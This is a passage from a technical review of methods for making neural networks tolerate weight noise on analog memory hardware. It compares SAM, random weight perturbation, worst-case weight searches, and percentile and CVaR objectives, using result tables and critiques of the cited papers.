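| 0.02 | 99.85% | 63.27% |
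| 0.08 | 82.11% | 64.17% |

At a test noise of 0.05, the network trained at 0.08 scored 54.26% on test images, compared with 48.54% for the network trained at 0.05. The expectation-based model with the correct variance gives the right objective for the training examples, but optimizing it exactly may not produce the best network for new examples.

The published scores are probably somewhat optimistic because, for every network, the researchers kept the training epoch (one pass through the training images) with the highest accuracy on the noisy test images. A designer would have to choose the epoch without seeing the test images.

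This choice may also favour SAM. Under SAM and ordinary training, noisy accuracy peaked before the end of training and then declined. Under strong RWP it kept rising and then levelled off, so the stopping time mattered less.

The gradients may explain the decline. Near the end of training, the gradient at RWP's disturbed point was almost perpendicular to the ordinary gradient. SAM's gradient still had a large component in the ordinary direction, so it kept pushing the network towards the sharper minimum that ordinary training finds.

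### Why SAM falls behind when the noise is strong

The best rho was 0.2 or 0.3 at every level of test noise, although one would expect stronger noise to call for a larger rho. At a test noise of 0.07, raising rho to 0.8 cut accuracy to 19%, well below that of ordinary training.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* attributes this to the vanishing gradients described earlier, which stall training before it reaches a low loss. Under SAM, gradients were much smaller throughout training than under RWP, and the parameters moved a shorter total distance.

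Small gradients alone are weak evidence, because a good flat minimum has them too. A better test is to change how training reaches the same final perturbation. On Tiny-ImageNet with test noise of 0.05, raising rho gradually from zero to 0.4 instead of keeping it constant increased accuracy from 13% to 52% on the training images and from 11% to 45% on the test images. With a constant rho, accuracy on the training images varied by about 11 points between noise draws and 8 between networks, but the improvement is much larger. At least part of SAM's failure therefore comes from the path training takes and not from its final objective.

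For RWP, the names of the paper's linear and quadratic schedules describe how the variance grows. Over a warm-up of length T, the quadratic schedule increases the variance as (t/T)², so the standard deviation grows linearly. Under the linear schedule, the standard deviation grows as the square root of t/T and reaches half its maximum after a quarter of the warm-up.

With the quadratic schedule, the best maximum rho for a test noise of 0.07 was 1.0, reached after about a quarter of training. The best maximum for RWP was 0.1, reached a little after the halfway point. The effect on CIFAR-100 was:

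| Method | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, constant | 79.12% | 53.61% |
| SAM, quadratic schedule | 79.49% | 60.24% |
| RWP, constant | 77.65% | 61.36% |
| RWP, quadratic schedule | 78.26% | 65.27% |

(The paper also gives 65.57% for the last entry.) The schedule narrows the gap at 0.07 from almost 8 points to about 5 but does not change the order.

### Other noise distributions and simulated memory

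SAM uses no information about the noise distribution, while in these tests RWP trained on noise of the same shape as the test noise. To check whether this explains RWP's advantage, the researchers tested the networks with Laplace noise, which produces more large errors than Gaussian noise of equal variance. SAM still performed better at the two lower noise levels and RWP at the two higher ones.

The shape of RWP's training noise made little difference. The best networks trained with Gaussian noise came within 0.4 points of the best trained with Laplace noise. This fits the trace formula, in which only the covariance of zero-mean noise matters.

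The paper also concludes that training with stronger noise than the test used worked best at every level of Laplace noise. But at the highest level, the best score came from training with the same Laplace noise as in the test, and the researchers didn't try stronger Laplace noise.

They then simulated two kinds of analog memory with programming errors that depend on the stored weight. The total error was about ten times as large for RRAM (resistive random-access memory) as for SONOS, a type of flash memory:

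| Training | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.61% | 79.31% |
| SAM, best constant rho | 68.42% | 80.28% |
| SAM, quadratic schedule | 66.16% | 80.84% |
| RWP, best constant noise | 73.96% | 78.95% |
| RWP, quadratic schedule | 74.33% | 78.89% |

As in the earlier tests, RWP is best on RRAM, the noisy memory, and SAM is best on SONOS, the accurate one. But the SONOS result is weak evidence about noise tolerance, because ordinary training scores 79.31% there, exactly as it does without noise. SAM scores highest on SONOS because its networks are more accurate without noise. Every RWP network does worse than ordinary training on SONOS, despite the paper's claim that both methods improve noise robustness on the simulated hardware. On RRAM, the schedule raises RWP's score slightly but lowers SAM's.

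### Searching for harmful disturbances

Measuring worst-case protection requires a search for bad disturbances. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) searched for them in analog memory with write-verify, where the hardware writes a value to a cell, reads it back and corrects it until the error is within a set tolerance. They assume each weight can then be off by at most 0.03, so the uncertainty set is a box.

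The search was meant to find the disturbance that leaves the fewest images correctly classified. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent, and the search instead uses the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The printed formula subtracts these scores in the wrong order, so minimising it would improve accuracy. The results imply that the software used the correct sign.

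For comparison, they tried 100,000 random draws and an existing attack on weights:

| Network and images | No noise | Lowest of 100,000 draws | Existing attack | Their search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 13.44% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 10.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
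| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The search was also much faster. For LeNet it took 5.5 minutes, compared with 15 hours for the random draws.

Random draws from a box miss its worst point for the same reason they miss the worst point on a ball. Suppose the loss has the same slope in each of 10,000 weights, and each weight's error is independent and uniform between −r and r. The worst disturbance then raises the loss by √(3 × 10,000), or about 173, times the standard deviation of the change caused by random noise.

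If the random model is right, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.003% of random draws of the errors would bring LeNet's accuracy below 97.34%. But an adversary who could choose the errors within the same limits could bring it down to 7.35%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that safety-critical uses may require testing every programmed chip, because random sampling could miss a disaster. Judging by their own numbers, this is more cautious than necessary if errors are independent. But they point out that manufacturing defects can be correlated across a chip, and their model omits these correlations, which could make harmful patterns much more common. Testing each finished chip accounts for any correlations because it measures the chip's actual disturbance.

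The failures would be hard to notice from the network's confidence. In the worst LeNet the search found, average confidence was 0.90 for wrong answers and 0.47 for correct ones. Most wrong answers were the digit 1.

### Whether training improves the bad cases

Yan and colleagues also compared training with random weight noise, a form of RWP, with adversarial training, which runs their search at each step and trains on the disturbance it finds. The scores below are the accuracy that remains under the worst disturbance found, with the standard deviation over three trained networks:

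| Network and images | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 7.35 ± 3.70% | 18.58 ± 0.80% | 98.26 ± 1.05% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27 ± 0.33% | 63.71 ± 3.76% | 67.09 ± 3.85% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 32.84 ± 17.20% | 34.84 ± 13.20% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 3.57 ± 3.48% | 7.41 ± 8.10% |

For LeNet, the two kinds of training clearly lead to different networks. Training with random noise gives it almost no protection, while adversarial training removes nearly all of the damage. For the other three networks, the two methods differ by less than the spread between training runs. Training with random noise even raises ConvNet's score from 4% to 64%, so average-case training can greatly improve worst-case performance.

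The adversarial scores may be too high because the same search produced both the training and test disturbances. A network can learn to resist one search and remain vulnerable to another. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy without noise, from 86.47% to 83.00% for ConvNet and from 95.60% to 93.41% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

More accurate programming also helps, but only with tight limits on weight error. To keep the worst-case loss of accuracy within five points, ConvNet needed a limit of 0.003 after ordinary training and 0.005 after adversarial training. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needed 0.005 and 0.008. These limits are all far below the usual 0.03, and meeting them would make programming take much longer. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy stayed below 20% even with a limit of 0.001.

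The 2022 search did not always find the worst disturbance. In a follow-up, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, the same researchers (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) used a faster search that repeatedly moves every weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. It reduced ConvNet's accuracy to 1.51%, compared with 4.27% for the earlier search. On LeNet it was less effective than the earlier search, reducing accuracy only to 11.31%. Neither search is guaranteed to find the worst disturbance, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower still.

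The follow-up also introduces A-TRICE, a training method that combines adversarial training with Gaussian noise capped at an upper threshold. Yan and colleagues report that it improves worst-case accuracy by up to 33%.

In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of work and repeat that methods which raise average accuracy can do surprisingly little for the worst case. They also describe SWIM, which applies write-verify only to the weights whose errors would raise the loss most. It estimates these effects from a Taylor expansion and stops once accuracy is acceptable. Choosing weights by size or layer works less well, because neither reliably predicts how much damage an error would cause.

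Selective programming can change which network a designer should choose. Suppose the steep direction at minimum A is a single weight, and write-verify cuts the error in that weight to a tenth. The error's standard deviation is then 0.01, and the ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends only 0.1 in that direction. A's average loss falls from 0.6 to 0.105, and its worst-case loss falls from 50.1 to 0.6. Doing the same for one weight at B leaves its average loss at 1.09 and its worst-case loss at 1.1, so A is now better under both models.

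### Random and chosen bit errors

Bit flips in digital memory can also cause parameter noise. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) addresses both accidental flips and those chosen by an adversary. In an unsigned eight-bit integer weight, flipping the last bit changes the value by 1, while flipping the first changes it by 128.

Suppose a network has 10,000 such weights and each bit flips with a probability of 0.1%. On average 80 bits flip, ten of which are first bits. An adversary who can flip 80 bits could choose only first bits, which would make the squared length of the disturbance six times the average for 80 random flips, and the disturbance about 2.4 times as long. Most of the extra harm could come from which weights the adversary chooses, since it can pick the 80 that matter most.

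A ball describes this set poorly because it also allows small changes to every weight. Limiting how many weights may deviate, as in Bertsimas and Sim's compromise, is closer to what the adversary can do.

### Why the simulations of Ang and colleagues cannot rank the models

Ang and colleagues tested one design for each noise model on the same digit-classification task, but these tests are not a fair comparison of the models because the noise was far stronger in the simulation of the expectation-based model. With 784 weights, the typical length of the noise was 28 in that simulation, compared with 1 in the other.

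The effect on a linear classifier's score shows how much this matters. Suppose the pixel values of an image form a vector of length 10:

| Noise | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in each weight | Standard deviation of 10 |
| Random direction, total length 1 | Standard deviation of 0.36 |
| Worst direction, total length 1 | At most 10 |

The simulation of the worst-case model uses random directions, which makes its noise 28 times weaker. Searching for the worst vector instead would have made the two simulations roughly comparable for a single image.

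Ang and colleagues compare each design with conventional federated training under that design's own noise, and with centralised training without noise. They never test the two designs under the same noise, so a larger improvement in one simulation could come from the noise level rather than the design.

The scores also come from the training images, although the data set includes 10,000 separate test images. Accuracy on training images can be misleading. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, the network with the lower training accuracy did better on new images.

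A fair comparison would run both networks under the same noise and report both their average accuracy over random draws and the lowest accuracy a strong search can find, measured on unseen images. For Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of 784 weights, the search should cover a ball of radius 28 to match the typical length of the noise vector, or 29.2 to contain 95% of draws. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* reports only the average score for its trained networks, while the 2022 training comparison by Yan and colleagues reports only the score under search.

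## Objectives between the average and the worst case

A good average can include a small share of very bad chips, while a worst-case search may find a disturbance that no chip will ever have. A designer who needs 95% or 99% of chips to work can choose an objective that gives more weight to harmful noise samples without guarding against every disturbance in a given set.

### Percentiles and outage

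The percentile objective minimises a chosen percentile of the loss over noise draws. The 95th percentile, for example, is the smallest value that L(w + delta) stays at or below in at least 95% of draws.

Minima A and B from the previous section have the same nominal loss, but A is steep in one direction and B curves gently in all 100. Under the Gaussian noise used there, the losses are:

| | A | B |
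|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| Average | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 90th percentile | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| 95th percentile | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| 99th percentile | 3.42 | 1.46 |
| Largest loss in the ball of radius 1 | 50.1 | 1.1 |

The better minimum changes from A to B at about the 87th percentile. A manufacturer who can discard the worst fifth of chips should choose A, and one who needs 95% of them to work should choose B. (B's largest loss in the ball is below its 95th percentile because about half of the draws fall outside the ball.)

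Radio engineers usually fix the limit and minimise or bound the probability of exceeding it. The outage probability is the chance that signal quality falls below a required level, and the beamforming designs of Wang and colleagues keep this probability below a stated value. For a network, an outage is a loss above the limit. With a limit of 1.2, A fails in 14% of draws and B in 23%, but with a limit of 1.5, A fails in 9% and B in 0.5%.

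In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) use a percentile objective for disturbed inputs. They state that ignoring the worst half of the draws recovers the average loss if the noise is symmetric. Symmetric noise is not enough, because the losses themselves must have equal mean and median. At minimum A, for example, the noise is symmetric but the median loss is 0.33 and the average is 0.60.

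### The mean of the worst draws

A percentile does not depend on how large the losses above it are. If the worst 5% of losses at B all rose to 1,000, the 95th percentile would still be 1.34.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst draws. For the worst 5%, it is 2.89 at A and 1.41 at B. B has the lower CVaR when the fraction is below about 37%. CVaR is never lower than the matching percentile, so a limit on CVaR also limits the percentile.

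A program can compute CVaR without sorting the draws. For a worst fraction ρ, it is the smallest value, over all numbers α, of

α + E[max(0, L(w + delta) − α)]/ρ.

Suppose the losses 1 to 10 are equally likely and ρ is 20%. The two worst losses average 9.5. At α = 8 the formula gives 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5, and at α = 5 it gives 12.5. The α that minimizes the formula is always a percentile of the loss, so the minimization gives both that percentile and the average of the worst losses.

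### Power means and exponential weights

For a non-negative loss, the power mean of order q is the average of L(w + delta)^q, raised to the power 1/q. It equals the average at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) propose it in *Robustness between the worst and average case* to measure robustness between the random and adversarial cases.

The squared loss of Ang and colleagues corresponds to q = 2. At that order, A scores 0.93 and B scores 1.11, so A is still better under their objective. At q = 3, A scores 1.28 and B scores 1.12, so B is better.

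Exponential tilting gives a similar scale. The tilted loss is

(1/t) log E[exp(t L(w + delta))],

which for small t is approximately the average loss plus t/2 times its variance. Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, apply it to parameter disturbances in a ball, where it moves from the average to the maximum as t grows. With unbounded Gaussian noise it can become infinite. At A this happens once t reaches 1, and at B only at t = 50.

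Robey and colleagues object that q and t are hard to choose because neither corresponds to a share of draws. Markov's inequality provides a partial link. If the power mean of order 10 is 0.5, at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of draws have a loss of 1 or more.

### Which objectives are convex

If L is convex and the noise does not depend on w, CVaR and the tilted loss are convex for any noise distribution that keeps them finite. The same holds for power means with q of at least 1 if L is also non-negative. Li and colleagues show that tilting also preserves strong convexity, which means that the curvature is everywhere at least some fixed positive amount. But they find that the gradient can change more abruptly as t grows, which makes training harder.

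A percentile of the loss can be non-convex. For example, if L(w) = w² and delta is 0 in 80% of draws, 1 in 10% and −1 in 10%, the 90th percentile of L(w + delta) is 0.25 at w = 0.5 and at w = −0.5, but 1 at their midpoint, w = 0. This is one reason Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, which they describe as the tightest convex upper bound on the percentile.

Under Gaussian parameter noise, however, every percentile of a convex loss is convex in w, by Prékopa's theorem on integrals of log-concave functions. In practice this helps less than it seems to, because a program estimates the percentile from a finite number of draws, and that estimate can have the same bumps as the three-value example.

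### Experiments with disturbed inputs

Rice and colleagues and Robey and colleagues both disturb images, not weights. Rice and colleagues' main contribution is a way to estimate power means of high order, which random draws miss. Their method, path sampling, has three steps:

1. Choose a series of exponents t rising from 0 to q.
2. For each t, draw a disturbance with probability proportional to its original density times loss^t.
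3. Take the geometric mean of the losses at these disturbances.

This works because the slope of log E[L^t] with respect to t is the average of log L under the distribution in step 2. Averaging that slope from t = 0 to t = q gives the logarithm of the power mean. Rice and colleagues draw the disturbances with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves each disturbance like a particle with momentum, pushes it toward higher loss using the loss gradient, and reflects it at the edge of the allowed set.

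For an ordinary classifier of MNIST digits, random sampling and path sampling both gave an average loss of 0.043. At q = 100, the estimate was 0.251 with 2,000 random draws and 1.420 with path sampling, which used 100 samples of 20 steps each. A direct attack reached a loss of 11.6.

Rice and colleagues also trained on these estimates. At q = 100, path sampling produced a digit classifier with a power mean of 0.304, compared with 0.388 for random draws with the same number of iterations. At q = 10, random draws did better, with 0.058 against 0.075. Training on CIFAR-10 was much harder because of the number of samples needed.

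Robey and colleagues instead minimise CVaR. For each image in a batch, their program draws several random disturbances and adjusts α by gradient descent. It then updates the network using only the disturbances whose loss exceeds α. The test measures the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random disturbances. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changing by up to 8/255, the results were:

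| Training | No disturbance | At least 99% of disturbances | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random disturbances | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Best adversarial method (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

CVaR training leads the next best method by 5.65 points on the 99% measure (the paper rounds this up to six). It reduces accuracy on undisturbed images only slightly, but it does not protect against an attack.

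### What carries over to parameters

The definitions apply unchanged to L(w + delta), and training programs already compute the gradients with respect to w that the methods require. A theoretical result for linear classifiers also carries over to disturbances in the weights, because the score is a product of weights and inputs. Robey and colleagues show that protecting such a classifier against most disturbances in a high-dimensional ball lowers its accuracy only slightly, because few random disturbances point in the harmful direction. In 784 dimensions, protecting against 95% of the ball requires tolerating a shift of about 6% of its radius in that direction.

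Both groups calculate a power mean, percentile or CVaR for each image and then average over images. This order has to be reversed, because a chip's programming error is the same for every image and the designer needs the percentile of the chip's average loss. Suppose each of ten images is misclassified by 10% of chips. Every chip might misclassify exactly one image and be 90% accurate, or one chip in ten might misclassify all ten images and be useless. Error statistics calculated separately for each image are the same in both cases.

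Neither group tests parameter noise, so their accuracy gains may not occur under it. Li and colleagues come closer to testing it. Their method draws three or five small random perturbations of the weights, moves each one step toward higher loss, and counts the gradients at the points with higher loss more heavily. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 trained this way reached a test accuracy of 77.78%, compared with 76.52% for SAM and 77.52% for the better of two SAM versions with a similar computing budget.

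They also added Gaussian noise to the weights of the finished networks. The tilted network had a lower mean loss and a lower variance than the SAM and ordinary networks at every noise level they tested. This is evidence of better tolerance to random noise, but they report no percentile. Their sampler only roughly approximates the tilted loss. As printed, it takes the uphill step even when t = 0, so setting t = 0 does not reproduce training on the average loss.

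### Raising a low percentile on analog hardware

Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, train directly for the 1st percentile of accuracy under parameter noise, the level that accuracy falls below in only 1% of noise draws. They reject the absolute worst case as a target because they put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Their simulations treat the errors in different memory devices as uncorrelated.

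The method is a variant of RWP with right-censored Gaussian noise. The program draws Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₜ for each weight and replaces every value above 2σₜ with 2σₜ, but leaves large negative values unchanged. It also searches for the best σₜ between zero and twice the hardware's noise level. To do this, it trains three networks with different values of σₜ, estimates the 1st percentile of each after every pass through the data, copies the best network and narrows the range.

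For LeNet on the MNIST digits, Yan and colleagues report these 1st-percentile accuracies:

| Device noise | No training noise | Gaussian | Right-censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70.72% | 95.59% | 95.99% |
| 0.20 | 19.81% | 66.04% | 77.82% |
| 0.30 | 8.58% | 23.09% | 38.51% |
| 0.40 | 6.05% | 10.38% | 17.94% |

The device noise is a standard deviation in units of one conductance step. With two devices per weight, a value of 0.30 gives an error of about 8% of the largest weight. The largest gain over Gaussian training, 15.42 points, occurs at this noise level, but the resulting accuracy of 38.51% is still too low for most uses, so the gain at 0.20 is more useful. On CIFAR-10, the largest gains were 25.09 points for VGG-8 and 26.01 for ResNet-18. All of these devices were simulated.

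The theory behind the method is wrong. Yan and colleagues expand the loss in a single weight and conclude that a steeper slope lowers the loss in the bad draws. To get there, they treat the Gaussian density as constant, which is reasonable only for disturbances much smaller than the standard deviation. Covering 99% of draws takes 2.6 standard deviations. Consider two points with the same nominal loss, a curvature of 1 and noise of variance 1. If the slope is 0, the 99th percentile of the rise in loss is 3.32. If the slope is 1, it is 5.03, so the steeper point is worse. (The printed formula also uses the 1% share where its derivation requires 99%.)

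From this they conclude that training noise should have a nonzero mean. But censoring at 2σₜ shifts the mean by less than 1% of σₜ. Left-censoring shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Yet right-censored noise beat every alternative by at least 8.76 points in their comparison.

The gains may come partly from the search over noise levels. Conventional Gaussian training uses the hardware's own noise level, whereas the new method can use up to twice as much. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* found that training with extra noise helps. Running the same search for Gaussian training would show how much the censoring adds.

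Later work on analog memory does not consistently use percentiles as the objective. Qin and colleagues recommend the 1st percentile as a practical target. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) describes a training method that runs the same weights with increasing noise and gives the resulting outputs a negative coefficient in the objective. Its headline result is an improvement of up to 46.71% in average performance.

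### The cost of sampling rare draws

RWP needs one noise draw per step. An objective for the worst 1% of draws needs many more because, on average, only one draw in 100 falls in that tail. For the worst 0.1%, the same precision takes ten times as many draws. Each draw of parameter noise requires a separate run of the network.

Yan and colleagues use 300 draws per estimate during training, so the 1st percentile is roughly the third-lowest accuracy. The true share of draws below that value could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.4%. For the final results they use 10,000 draws, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 points.

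Path sampling reduces this computation by moving towards harmful disturbances. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) instead extrapolates. It fits the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve from extreme-value theory, to the amounts by which simulated losses exceed a threshold, and computes CVaR from the fitted curve. Those losses come from a decision policy rather than noisy weights. The approach could transfer to weight noise, but its accuracy depends on whether the far tail follows the fitted curve.

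Rare failures can also be specific to particular networks. *FLARE* (2026) adds weight noise to 616 pairs of models that estimate probability distributions. With noise of 2% of the average weight size, the median change in loss was 0.01%, but the largest was 9.58%. Testing one network with many noise samples would not show that another network is fragile.

### When the noise distribution is uncertain

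Percentiles, CVaR and power means all depend on the assumed noise. Suppose a designer calculates the 95th percentile of the loss at A and B assuming σ = 0.1, but the hardware has σ = 0.12. The loss then exceeds the calculated value on 10% of chips at A, instead of 5%, and on 83% at B. The increase is larger at B because the losses there cluster tightly around their average, which rises from 1.10 to 1.54. B still has the lower 95th percentile at σ = 0.12.

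The noise level can also vary. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) criticises the usual assumption that noise is constant over time and across devices. It draws a new noise level for each training image and adds the noise to activations, though the same idea would work for weights. If Gaussian noise has a σ of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, errors larger than 4 are 11 times as common as under a single Gaussian with the same variance. An objective that depends on the tail is therefore sensitive to variation in the noise level, even when the covariance is right.

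Distributionally robust training minimises the largest average loss over a set of distributions. As *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) explains, this objective is an upper bound on the average loss under the true distribution if the set contains that distribution. The objective is also convex when L is, because it is then a maximum of convex averages.

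One possible set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. A quadratic loss has the same average under all of them. For the earlier example of max(0, 1 − w) at w = 1.1 with σ = 0.5, the largest average is 0.205, compared with 0.153 under Gaussian noise. For w⁴, the average has no upper limit, so the designer would have to restrict the set further, for example by limiting the size of the disturbance.

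CVaR also has a distributionally robust interpretation. The CVaR of the worst 5% is the largest average loss over all distributions that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the assumed distribution does. This protects against many errors in the noise model, but not against assuming a variance that is slightly too low, because the ratio of the true Gaussian density to the assumed one then has no upper limit. At B, the average loss of 1.54 under σ = 0.12 exceeds the CVaR of 1.41 that the designer calculated for σ = 0.1.

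A Wasserstein ball can cover that error. It contains every distribution within a given distance of a reference. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (2024) centres such a ball on the training data, but a designer could centre one on the assumed parameter noise. With 100 weights, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.12 moves the draws by a root-mean-square distance of 0.2. The largest average loss over all distributions within that distance is 1.54 at B and 4.6 at A, where all the extra noise can go into the one steep direction.
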